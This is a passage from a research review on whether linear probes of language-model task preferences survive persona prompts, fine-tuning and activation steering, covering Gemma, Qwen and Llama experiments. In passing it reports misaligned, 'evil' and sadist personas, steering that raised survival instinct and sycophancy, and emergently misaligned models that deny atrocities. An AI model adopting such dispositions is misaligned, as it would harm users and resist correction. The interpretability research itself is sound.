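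There is some reason to suspect the prompt, because on Qwen without fine-tuning, the Damien Kross prompt shrank the probe's difference between harmful and benign items nearly to zero but did not reverse it. If the Assistant's probe doesn't show which of the two a prompted sadist prefers, it may predict that sadist's utilities poorly even before any fine-tuning.

The successful experiment on Llama differs from the one on Qwen in many other ways:

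| | Llama's misaligned character | Qwen's sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 122 billion |
| Training | DPO, then 12,000 transcripts about the character | 1,485 transcripts |
| Persona prompt during measurement | None | Present |
| Layer reported | Best of five for this character | 38 |
| Correlation with the original model's utilities | −0.14 | Not reported |
| r of the original model's probe | +0.25 | −0.10 |

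Any of these differences might matter. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress the preferences of different personas into a shared set of directions, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. The results on Llama, Gemma and Qwen fit that idea. But Qwen is also the only mixture-of-experts model of the three, which means that each token passes through only part of its network. And the probe on Qwen followed stated preferences about cheese just as well as the probe on Gemma did, so a probe can sometimes follow a change in preferences even in a large model.

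The most informative control would be to test the Assistant's probe on the original Qwen with the same sadist prompt, tasks and layer. If r was again about −0.10 and the baseline was similar, there would be no reason to attribute the poor transfer to fine-tuning. If the probe did clearly better on the prompted sadist, fine-tuning would be the more likely cause. Even then, as with prompted personas, poor transfer alone would not show that the model computes the preferences differently.

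Researchers should also test the trained model without its persona prompt. With the existing measurements, this would cover the original and trained weights, each with and without the prompt. Researchers could then see whether the transfer breaks because of the prompt, the weights, or only the two together. They should first confirm that the trained model still chooses like a sadist without the prompt, since only about a quarter of its training examples showed the sadist's character without the prompt.

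Researchers could test whether fine-tuning itself makes the probe less accurate by training a third Qwen model on 1,485 harmless answers, just as Milano and Marocco trained a comparison model on healthy choices, and confirming that its task preferences hadn't changed. If the Assistant's probe still had an r of about 0.94, ordinary fine-tuning of this size would not be enough to explain the failure. If r dropped sharply, the sadist's result would be weak evidence about preferences.

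The two routes would be easier to compare on Llama, because the constitutions from *Open Character Training* are public and Maiya and colleagues already used system prompts to create the same characters for comparison. Researchers could measure the misaligned character's task preferences once with the constitution in the prompt and once with the character trained into the weights, applying the same probe both times at a layer chosen in advance. The same characters exist for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so repeating the test on those models would show whether the result depends on the model.

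## Implanting preferences by activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged, so any change in behaviour must come from the vector. But a probe takes the same activations as input, so a change in its score is harder to interpret than one caused by a prompt or fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues used steering mainly to test whether adding the preference vector changes what the model chooses.

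### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Researchers call two different procedures "contrastive". One is a way of making a steering vector, called contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and ended each one in two ways, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations x at those letters:

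v = (1/n) Σ [ x(question, letter for the behaviour) − x(question, letter for the opposite) ]

Both versions contain the same question, so most of what is irrelevant to the behaviour cancels out. The experimenter then adds a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt:

x ← x + c·v

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, to steer a model. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to models' preference for their own output when they judge pairs of texts.

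Gilg and colleagues use "contrastive" for where they add the vector. Their vector is the preference vector w. When the model chooses between two tasks, they add the vector to the tokens of one task and subtract it from the tokens of the other:

x ← x + c·N·w/‖w‖ on the tokens of task A

x ← x − c·N·w/‖w‖ on the tokens of task B

N is the average length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.06 means a push of 6% of that length. The opposite signs matter because the model's choice depends on the difference between the two tasks, which would not change if both became equally more favourable.

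### Steering Gemma's choices

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 23 on 150 pairs of harmful and benign tasks, showing each pair in both orders. In trials where it made a choice, Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time when c was −0.06 and about 99% of the time when c was +0.06. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

They picked layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs, but 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task from that set. They also chose 0.06 as the largest strength after seeing the results. These choices make the exact figures slightly optimistic but couldn't produce a swing from 1% to 99%.

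Steering only one of the two tasks moved choices by about half as much. When both tasks were benign, a negative push could stop Gemma from ever choosing the steered task, while a positive push left its choice rate near 50%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a positive push has little effect because Gemma already values most benign tasks highly. The choice formula alone doesn't predict such a ceiling. If two tasks both have utility 2, raising one to 3 should increase its choice rate from 50% to 84%. Any ceiling must therefore come from how the network responds to the vector. Results under the evil persona give this explanation some support. That persona doesn't start out liking benign tasks, and a positive push raised the choice rate on benign pairs above 70%.

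The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Across 20 layers, each with its own probe, steering worked well only between layers 17 and 26, although the probes generalise best at layer 32. This probably explains why *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found a much weaker effect. That report steered with the layer-31 vector and shifted choices by only about 17%, even though it used 300 pairs on which Gemma was already undecided. A random vector shifted them by −0.8%.

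Another experiment suggests why layer 31 is too late. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, copied the activation at the token that closes the user's turn, and pasted it into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. If that token holds the choice, the model should now pick the other task. Pasting at any single layer up to layer 24 almost never changed the choice. Pasting at layers 28 to 34 changed it more than half the time, and pasting stopped working at layer 35. Much of the information about the choice therefore seems to have moved by about layer 28 from the task tokens to the end of the turn, where steering the task tokens can no longer affect it. The earlier report's ratings fit this account. When Gemma rated single tasks, steering the task tokens had no noticeable effect, while steering the marker that opens the model's turn changed the ratings in two of three formats.

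The Assistant's vector also worked under all six persona prompts. On average, the personas chose the steered task about 5% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 95% at +0.06, and the increase ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points across personas. The evil persona chose a benign task over a harmful one when Gilg and colleagues steered towards the benign task. This suggests that the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since a positive push should then have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied it. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation barely weakened the effect.

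This is good evidence against a simple obedience explanation, but the vector might still mark a stretch of text as the thing to do next without representing it as good. Such a marker would affect a choice between two tasks in the same way an evaluation would.

Steering open-ended answers, where there are no two tasks to mark, gives some evidence that the vector's effect depends on the character the model is playing and that the vector doesn't contain evil as fixed content. A judge model rated how evil the answers were. Under the evil persona, a steering strength of only 0.03 raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while under the Assistant persona the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. Steering also changes how readily Gemma refuses, which may account for part of the increase.

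### What steering can implant

In the two-task experiments, the experimenter decides which tokens receive the positive push, so Gemma doesn't need to recognise what a task is about, as a model that adores cheese would. If the experimenter swaps the signs, the preference reverses. This is a revealed preference, since the model reliably chooses the positively steered task, but it is a preference for whatever the experimenter has marked. To implant a liking for cheese the way a sentence does, a single vector would have to be applied equally to every token and raise the model's preference for cheese tasks more than for others.

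Comparisons with prompting suggest that steering is better at implanting broad dispositions than specific ones. Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability Llama 2 13B gave to answers showing each of seven behaviours:

| Behaviour | No prompt or vector | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards sooner) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
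| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Neither method was consistently more effective, and for most behaviours combining them had a larger effect than either alone. The test favours steering because it used the same kind of multiple-choice question that had produced the vectors.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tests steering on free text, with targets at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the targets, from broadest to most specific, were to sound enthusiastic, to use celebratory emphasis, and to include the word "hooray". Answers were scored from 0 to 4, combining how well they met the target with their fluency and their relevance to the request. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with a mean difference scored 2.76 on the broadest targets and 0.07 on the most specific, while prompting scored around 3 at all three levels. A vector trained directly scored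 1.72 on the most specific targets, so part of the failure comes from how the vector is made.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar division on Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above prompting at 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Steered text was also much less coherent, averaging 49.3 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. As steering strength increased, the trait became more pronounced, then faded while the text deteriorated.

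These studies judged what models write, and a liking for a topic may behave differently when measured by choices between tasks. But a taste for cheese is specific, like "hooray" and Marie Curie, so a mean-difference vector may well implant it less reliably than telling the model "You adore cheese" does. An experimenter should check how much steering changes the model's choices before testing a probe.

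### The failure on Qwen

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference vector predicted choices better than on Gemma, but steering with it hardly changed them. At the layers where Gilg and colleagues steered, the probe's r was 0.946 on Qwen and 0.874 on Gemma. The swing in choices was 0.06 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly at Qwen's best layer produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase.

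This pilot used ten pairs of tasks, enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested but too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mixture-of-experts design may explain the smaller effect. They cite other work in which researchers regained control of such models by using steering methods that account for token routing.

The choice of layers may also explain why steering didn't work on Qwen. Gemma's effective layers, 17 to 26 of 62, are about 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The pilot tested six layers on Qwen, at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, so it skipped the whole range in which Gemma responds. It tried stronger pushes only at 79%, where steering doesn't work on Gemma either. Qwen's effective range may be at a different depth, but researchers should test layers between 25% and 50% before drawing any conclusion about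 the effect of its size or design.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and control. It found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates realized gains and losses from those that exist only on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. Steering along this direction left the model's median bet unchanged at every strength. A similar vector, built from all the prompt pairs, not just the training pairs, also barely changed the model's answers when it was asked directly whether a text described a realized or a paper outcome. The experiment may therefore show only that vectors of this kind were weak, not that the model ignores the distinction when betting.

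*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and how much steering changed the answer (r = −0.002). Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer a model to the right answer even though the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers directly into predicted words, can't decode that answer at any layer.

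### Why a good probe can steer badly

The best direction for predicting something isn't generally the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is a task's favourability plus its length, and the second is its length alone. A probe should use the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves only the favourability. But if liked and disliked tasks are equally long on average, their mean activations differ only in the first entry, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the first entry by only 0.71 and also lowers the second by 0.71, which changes the apparent length.

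Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. If Δμ is the mean difference between two classes of text and Σ describes how activations vary within each class, their directions are

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the classes, as a probe does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but an intermediate direction steered better than either.

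Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a less regular pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. On unfamiliar data, trained classifiers detected deception and high-stakes situations best, while mean differences steered best. For sycophancy the ranking reversed, perhaps because the difference was in the last few words of each reply, so averaging over the whole reply diluted it. For two of the three behaviours, the best layers for steering were well before the best layer for detection, as on Gemma.

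The ridge probe that Gilg and colleagues use has a similar structure. With centred activations X and utilities u, its weights are

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀu

As α grows, w turns towards Xᵀu, a sum of activations weighted by utility, which acts like the mean difference (the average activation of liked tasks minus that of disliked ones). Gilg and colleagues chose α for prediction. On Gemma, r hardly depends on α over a wide range, so prediction is a poor guide to which value would steer best. On Qwen, an easy next step would be to try a much larger α or the mean difference itself.

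### Moving choices without being needed for them

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a direction by removing it, whereas steering adds to it. Gilg and colleagues subtracted the activation's component along the preference vector at every token while Gemma ran, then gave it the same choices again. Gemma's usual choice stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering works best.

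Adding a vector can change a model's choice even if the model doesn't need that vector to make the choice. Suppose a model adds up three internal signals, each +0.5, and picks task A if the total is positive. The total is 1.5, so it picks A. Adding −4 to one signal lowers the total to −2.5, and the model switches to B. Setting that signal to zero instead leaves a total of 1.0, and the model still picks A. Gemma plausibly works in a similar way, since probes can find other directions that predict utility after researchers remove the first.

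In the control for the ablation, removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference vector, with agreement between 75% and 96%. This doesn't contradict the steering control, because random steering could change many individual choices without favouring the steered task on average. But a random direction typically accounts for only about 1.4% of an activation's length, so it is surprising that removing it has any effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction may overlap slightly with several that the model uses. They also note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to be informative, and that removing several at once would be a better test.

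The ablation weakens the evidence that steering provides about the probe. One reason to steer was to rule out directions that carry information the model doesn't use. Steering shows that Gemma responds when an experimenter pushes its activations along the preference vector, possibly much further than tasks normally differ along it, but not that the normal differences between tasks along this vector drive Gemma's choices without steering.

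### Why a higher score can mean nothing

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards cheese and the preference probe's score for a cheese task goes up. If the probe uses activations from the place where the experimenter added the vector, the increase follows from arithmetic:

w·(x + cv) + b = (w·x + b) + c(w·v)

Adding c times a steering vector v to the activation that a linear probe reads changes the probe's score by c(w·v), where w is the probe's weights, regardless of what the model does next. Suppose the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.4, 0.1, −0.6) and the probe's constant is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.5. If v equals the weights, w·v is 0.53, and adding 2v raises the score to 1.56, even if the model then avoids the task. If v is (0.3, 0, 0.2), w·v is 0 and the score stays at 0.5, even if adding the vector makes the model choose cheese every time.

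Building the vector from contrasting prompts doesn't solve the problem. If v is the average difference between activations under "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", then w·v is the average difference between the probe's scores under those two prompts. If that difference is 0.7, adding v at the same layer must raise the score by 0.7, which the experimenter could have calculated from the prompted runs without steering. The increase is the same for every task, whether or not it concerns cheese, so the probe's ranking of tasks can't change.

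*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the same product to model behaviour. According to the paper, a push changes the odds of a preferred answer in proportion to how closely the push aligns with a preference direction, and the effect breaks down when the push is too strong. This claim about the model could be false, whereas the change in a probe's score at the steered site is fixed by arithmetic.

### A fair test

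Testing whether a probe detects an implanted preference requires a steering vector built without using the probe. To implant a preference for cheese tasks, for example, the experimenter could build the vector by contrastive activation addition, using statements about cheese and tasks that don't appear in the test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) then follows good practice by fixing the layer, position and strength before evaluation and comparing the vector with random ones of the same length. The experimenter also has to confirm that the model chooses cheese tasks more often with steering than without it.

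Probing at a later layer is necessary but not sufficient. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the vector is still there further on. If w′ is the weight vector of the probe at the later layer, the part of the score that the network itself has changed is

net change = w′·(x′ steered − x′ unsteered) − c(w′·v)

Suppose the vector raises a cheese task's score by 0.9 and a stamp-collecting task's by 0.7, and its direct contribution, c(w′·v), is 0.6. Subtracting that contribution leaves changes of 0.3 and 0.1. The difference of 0.2 between the tasks is more useful, because the direct contribution is the same for both and cancels.

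Probing at another token avoids the direct contribution. On Gemma, the experimenter could steer only the task's tokens at around layer 20 and apply the probe at the end of the user's turn at layer 32. The steering vector isn't added at that token, so any change there must come from the network's own processing. The prompt should contain a single task, because with two tasks the token at the end of the turn partly encodes the position of the chosen task. When Gilg and colleagues pasted in that activation from a prompt with unrelated tasks, the choice still changed about 31% of the time.

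Even then, the network might only be copying part of the added vector v from one token to another. To test for this, the experimenter can add a decoy, which is a random vector adjusted to have the same length as v and the same dot product with the probe's weight vector w. If the decoy raises the later score as much as v does but doesn't change the model's choices, the probe is picking up the copied vector. The experimenter can also remove from v its component along w before adding it. If the remaining vector still makes the model choose cheese, and the later score still rises for cheese tasks in particular, the network must have turned the implant into something the probe detects.

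A limited search found no study that ran this test on preferences. Berg and Kaiser's experiment with two "zones" came closest in one respect, because they built their vector without a preference probe. But they measured the choice itself and didn't test whether a probe trained on natural preferences would have predicted it.

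## Do the three routes use the same internal computation?

A prompt, a fine-tuning run and a steering vector can all make a model choose cheese tasks. Whether they do it in the same way depends on what "the same" means. It can mean at least three things:

- The routes produce the same behaviour if the model makes the same choices under each of them, so that the fitted utilities agree.
- They share a readable direction if one probe, without retraining, predicts the utilities under each of them.
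- They use the same circuit if the same parts of the network turn the tasks into a choice, so that editing one of those parts has the same effect under each route.

Routes that produce the same behaviour may not represent the preference along the same direction, and even those that do may use different circuits to compute it. Suppose the prompt says "You adore cheese" and the task is about Gruyère. The task's tokens could attend to that statement and pick up a positive signal from it. A fine-tuned model has no such statement in its prompt, but its new weights might add the signal whenever the word "Gruyère" appears. If both signals lie along the same direction by layer 20, one probe will detect both, even though the network computed them differently. The layers after 20 might then process the two signals identically, in which case the routes would differ only in how they produce the signal.

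### What each route changes in the forward pass

Tokens exchange information in a network's attention layers. Each token computes a query q and compares it with a key k from every token up to and including itself. It then takes a weighted average of those tokens' values v:

output = Σ aj vj, where aj is proportional to exp(q·kj / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. A prompt adds keys and values that later tokens can attend to. If a token gives a share π of its attention to the prompt, its output becomes

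new output = (1 − π)(old output) + π(weighted average of the prompt's values)

The shift is therefore π times the difference between the prompt's average value and the old output. If that difference is equally large for two tokens, one with π = 0.30 shifts thirty times as far as one with π = 0.01. This describes only the direct effect in one layer, because in later layers the queries, keys and values have changed too.

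LoRA fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. This adds BAx to the matrix's output for every token, where x is that token's activation. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the added term is (a·x)b. It always lies along b, but its strength varies with x. Steering adds cv at the chosen sites, with a fixed strength c. A rank-1 LoRA would act almost exactly like a steering vector if a·x were about the same for every token. Real fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at higher ranks, so it may not resemble steering closely.

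*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) cites a result by Dherin and colleagues (2025) indicating that the effects of prompting, steering and lightweight fine-tuning can all be represented as low-rank changes to the weights. This is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because if anything shifts a layer's output by δ when the input is x, replacing the layer's weight matrix W with W + δxᵀ/‖x‖² gives exactly the same shift. This change has rank 1, but it generally differs from token to token, whereas a fine-tuned model has to use one fixed change for every token.

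Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while prompting and steering leave the weights fixed and change what they operate on. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned preference still relies on the mechanisms the original model uses to choose.

### The argument for different circuits

The experiments on personas suggest the following argument:

1. A probe trained on one persona predicts the preferences of other prompted personas.
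2. Such a probe almost completely fails on a persona created by fine-tuning.
3. If a probe transfers between two conditions, they share a preference structure, and if it fails, they don't.
4. So prompted and fine-tuned preferences use different circuits.

Gilg and colleagues don't claim this much, and they leave open whether the result for their fine-tuned sadist holds for other personas, architectures or ways of changing the weights.

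The premise about prompted personas is true of Gemma, though the probes explain less than half of the variation in the other personas' utilities. The premise about fine-tuning is based on one Qwen model, which also had a persona prompt during the measurements. This second premise is not true in general, because the original Llama's probe transferred to characters trained into Llama's weights, including the misaligned one.

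The weakest premise is the one linking probe transfer to internal structure. A probe can fail even when the representation it targets is present. A new probe fitted to the sadist's own activations predicted its utilities fairly well, so the information was there, but the old probe wasn't aligned with it.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because whether a probe transfers doesn't establish how a network computes a choice. In the Gruyère example, the probe transferred even though the circuits were different. A probe can also fail to transfer when the circuits are similar, if fine-tuning moves the information to a new direction and the rest of the circuit changes to match.

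### When a direction rotates

Suppose the original model stores a task's favourability in the first entry of an activation, and a probe has the weights (1, 0). Fine-tuning then moves favourability to the second entry and adjusts the later layers to use it there. The old probe's scores no longer track favourability, although the model may compute and use it much as before. Researchers call this a rotation of the direction, and they usually measure it by training a new probe and taking the cosine between the new and old weights.

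LoRA limits how freely fine-tuning can rotate the favourability direction. Each low-rank update can change only a few directions, and the rest of the later weights still respond to favourability along its old direction. If fine-tuning moved favourability without adjusting the later layers, the model's choices would stop depending on it. A real rotation should therefore come with matching changes in the later layers, which researchers could look for.

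The best probe can also change when the information it reads is still in the same place. In the earlier example, the activation's first entry is favourability plus task length and its second is length alone, so the best weights are (1, −1). If fine-tuning stops length from affecting the first entry, the best weights become (1, 0). The cosine between the two probes is 0.71, even though favourability is in the first entry both before and after fine-tuning.

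Interpreting the cosine between two models' probes also requires knowing how much probes differ when the model stays the same. Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's utilities and preference probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five task collections. The new probes had cosines between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original. The lowest came from leaving out Alpaca, although the refitted utilities for the remaining tasks still correlated at 0.931 with the originals. So a cosine of 0.7 between two models' preference probes could be entirely due to different training tasks. If nothing in the model has changed, probes trained on identical material should agree more closely than this.

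### Five interventions compared on truth

The closest comparison of the routes concerns truth rather than preference. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five types, such as a Renaissance advisor. They wanted to know whether a model that talks like Darwin also represents his outdated beliefs as true.

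They created the characters in four ways: a detailed system prompt; a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never named the character; persona fine-tuning, which trained a LoRA on 300 answers in the character's voice; and character training, using the method from *Open Character Training*. For comparison, they also tested models that don't play a historical character but have emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

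The test uses two kinds of false statement. Era-believed statements, such as the claim that light travels through an aether, are false today, but the character would have accepted them. Era-false statements cover similar topics, but the character would have known they were false. A probe that tracks only present-day truth should score the two kinds alike. For the misaligned models, the main test statements deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible for them.

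The truth probe was a linear classifier trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The "lift" is how far an intervention raises the scores of false statements on this scale. The researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model, but used the original probe for prompts and in-context examples, which don't change the model's weights.

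These are the main results on Llama:

| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported lift | +0.05 | +0.124 | +0.28 |
| Cosine between new and original probes, layer 56 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Stands by false claims when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Reasons in line with false claims | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, in-context examples and persona fine-tuning change what a model says but have little effect on its representation of truth. Emergent misalignment changes that representation much more, and character training has an intermediate effect. They suggest that persona fine-tuning points a model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview.

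The prompt results are an example of a small change. On Llama at layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the unscaled truth scores of every kind of statement, including era-believed statements by 0.91 and era-false ones by 1.88. The character's false beliefs therefore scored higher relative to other falsehoods, even though their own scores fell.

At layer 56, this relative advantage was +0.86 with the persona prompt alone and +0.93 with the prompt and persona fine-tuning together, so fine-tuning seems to have added very little to the prompt's effect.

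In-context examples had a less specific effect. On Llama at layer 30, the advantage was +0.88 with 32 facts about the right character, +0.67 with facts about the other characters, and about +0.33 with neutral encyclopaedia facts. Most of the effect on Llama didn't depend on whose life the examples described. On Qwen, only facts about the right character gave a positive average advantage.

### What the truth results can support

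The three lifts in the table are different quantities. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the rise in era-believed statements. The figure for character training is that rise minus the rise in era-false statements, measured at layer 30. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and a different set of statements.

Layer 56 is the better layer for comparing the routes. The researchers trained the original probe on plain text but applied it to statements in a chat format. On Llama, it still separated true from false statements well at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, the era-believed advantage was +0.201 for character training and close to zero for persona fine-tuning. The order is the same as reported, but character training is closer to emergent misalignment.

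On Qwen, whether character training or persona fine-tuning had the larger era-believed advantage depends on the probe. With retrained probes, the advantage was +0.089 for character training and +0.047 for persona fine-tuning. With the original probe, it was +0.050 for character training and +0.089 for persona fine-tuning. Prompts and in-context examples both had +0.033. The probe results alone therefore don't establish that character training changed Qwen's representation of truth more than persona fine-tuning did.

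The cosines also need careful reading, because how far a probe rotates is a poor measure of how far the represented beliefs have changed. Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning and 0.58 after emergent misalignment, and take the difference as a sign that emergent misalignment goes deeper. But the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, the lowest of the three. Character training therefore rotated the probe more than emergent misalignment did, but produced a smaller reported lift.

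The original model's probe can still work even when a probe retrained on the modified model points in a different direction. When the researchers applied the original Llama's probe and scale to the misaligned Llama, the lift on statements denying atrocities was +0.48, compared with +0.29 for the retrained probe. For character training, the original probe at layer 56 gave an advantage of only +0.04. Keeping its direction but recalculating the 0 and 1 points on the trained model raised this to +0.39, so most of the shift was visible along the old direction once the scale was right. Recalculating the scale can't improve the probe's result on Qwen's fine-tuned sadist, because that result is a correlation, which doesn't change when scores are shifted or rescaled.

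The behavioural tests show that similar behaviour can come with different internal changes. In one test, the model makes a false claim and the user replies that many experts disagree. Models with character training and models with emergent misalignment stood by their claims about equally often, even though their lift differed. But some of the misaligned models' persistence was general stubbornness, since they also defended false claims about neutral facts.

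Unequal amounts of training don't seem to explain the contrast with persona fine-tuning. With 7,049 examples each, a Llama trained to play Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and stood by 3.3% of her false beliefs, while a misaligned Llama had a lift of +0.44 and stood by 45.8% of its false claims. This control used only one character. The misaligned model's lift was also well above the +0.28 in the main results for the same number of examples, so differences of about 0.1 between interventions may not mean much.

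These results don't carry over directly to preferences. A model can play Darwin convincingly while still representing modern facts as true, but it can't choose tasks as Darwin would without using Darwin's preferences in some form. A prompt may therefore change a preference representation much more than a truth representation. The preference vector's response to the evil persona on Gemma fits this.

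Fine-tuning can change a model's internal computation in different ways. In this experiment, persona fine-tuning resembled prompting more than it resembled emergent misalignment, even though both kinds of fine-tuning change the weights. Half of the training data for Qwen's sadist came from research on emergent misalignment. The sadist's poor transfer might therefore come from that data rather than from fine-tuning in general, although no experiment has separated the two explanations.

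### Evidence for overlap

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use a single formula to describe both steering vectors and examples in a prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of a particular persona, such as a psychopath. Before the question, they showed it up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona. They also used contrastive activation addition to steer it towards or away from the persona.

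Their model treats the persona as a hypothesis that the network can believe to a greater or lesser degree. Examples count as evidence for it, and steering changes its prior probability. If N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength, the log-odds of answering like the persona are

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting belief, a is the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. With a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model reaches even odds after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering with m = 1 reduces the gap from 4 to 2, so four examples are enough. Steering with m = −1 raises the number of examples needed to 36.

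For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answer probabilities across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. Small Qwen and Gemma models showed similar patterns.

This supports a common description of the behaviour, but it isn't evidence of a common circuit, because two separate mechanisms that each add to the score for "Yes" would also have effects that add up in log-odds. Additivity may even count slightly against a shared bottleneck, since one with limited capacity would make the combined effect smaller than the sum. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the network implements its beliefs. They also found that vectors built from prompts with several examples steered less well than vectors built from single questions, after both had been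 scaled to the same length. This fits poorly with the idea that examples simply push activations further along the steering vector.

The formula has only been tested on concepts with two alternatives and vectors built in one way. It no longer fits when steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. The formula also doesn't cover fine-tuning.

For fine-tuned models, the evidence of overlap comes from probes. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 14,400 statements on the Llama fine-tuned to play Darwin, using both the original truth probe and one retrained on that model, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.99. The original truth probe also detected the shift in the misaligned models, and the original Llama's preference probe transferred to its trained characters. So fine-tuning often leaves the original model's directions usable, though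 the circuits that write to those directions could still differ.

### Evidence for difference

Heyman and Vandeputte directly measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model write an answer under a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the same answer through the model without that request and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the difference at each token is the effect of the request.

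On Llama-3.2-3B, the request had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. Heyman and Vandeputte observed the same unevenness for other traits and models. The attention formula predicts this unevenness if tokens differ in how much they attend to the request. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every steered token, so it can't reproduce the pattern, even if it produces equally sycophantic answers.

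The difference may be mostly one of strength, however. Heyman and Vandeputte built a kind of steering that keeps a single direction z but sets its strength separately for each token:

x ← x + α · max(0, w·x + b) · z

Here α sets the overall strength, and w and b belong to a small probe that estimates how strongly the prompt would have affected the token. They trained w, b and z to imitate the prompt's effect on activations. This steering outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, and on two it also compared favourably with prompting. So for some traits, a prompt roughly pushes activations along one direction, by an amount that depends on the token. A rank-1 LoRA has nearly the same form, since its effect is (a·x)b, where b is now a vector, but it has no cut-off at zero.

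The approximation was poor for some instructed traits. For these, the researchers sometimes got better results by training the steering to make the prompted answer more probable, without requiring the activations to match. Steering can therefore produce the same behaviour as a prompt without the same activations.

These experiments tested traits of written answers, so the finding that a request for sycophancy acts roughly along a single direction may not hold for a preference statement such as "You adore cheese". But the same subtraction would work for preferences. Researchers could run identical tasks through Gemma with a statement, a fine-tuned LoRA or a steering vector, subtract the original model's activations each time, and compare the differences token by token.

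### Where Gemma stores a choice

To compare circuits, researchers need to know where in the network a choice is made. Gilg and colleagues used activation patching to partly map this in Gemma. They copied the activation at the end of the user's turn into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order.

Copying it at every layer at once changed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 usable runs. The layers at which steering and single-layer copying work suggest that the network marks the tasks' own tokens up to about layer 26, then gathers the choice at the end of the turn and uses it there before layer 35.

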